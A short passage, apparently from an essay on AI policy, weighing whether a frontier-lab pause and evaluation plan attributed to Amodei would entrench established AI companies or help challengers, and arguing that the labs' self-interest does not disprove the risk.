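Amodei's plan could help or hurt established AI companies. Rules that apply only to frontier labs would spare most start-ups. A wait after each much stronger model would hurt the leading lab most, because competitors could use the time to catch up. But if every lab had to wait after each advance, the rule might also preserve the present ranking, because challengers would have to stop as often as the leaders. The effect depends on where a law sets the threshold, who pays for the evaluators, and whether a newcomer can pass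 the same tests without years of contacts in government.

The danger could be real even if the labs would profit from such rules. Airlines benefit from safety standards that keep out careless competitors, and passengers benefit too. Most of the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* own shares in the companies that a badly written law would protect, so their support is better evidence that they take the risk seriously than that any particular law is good.
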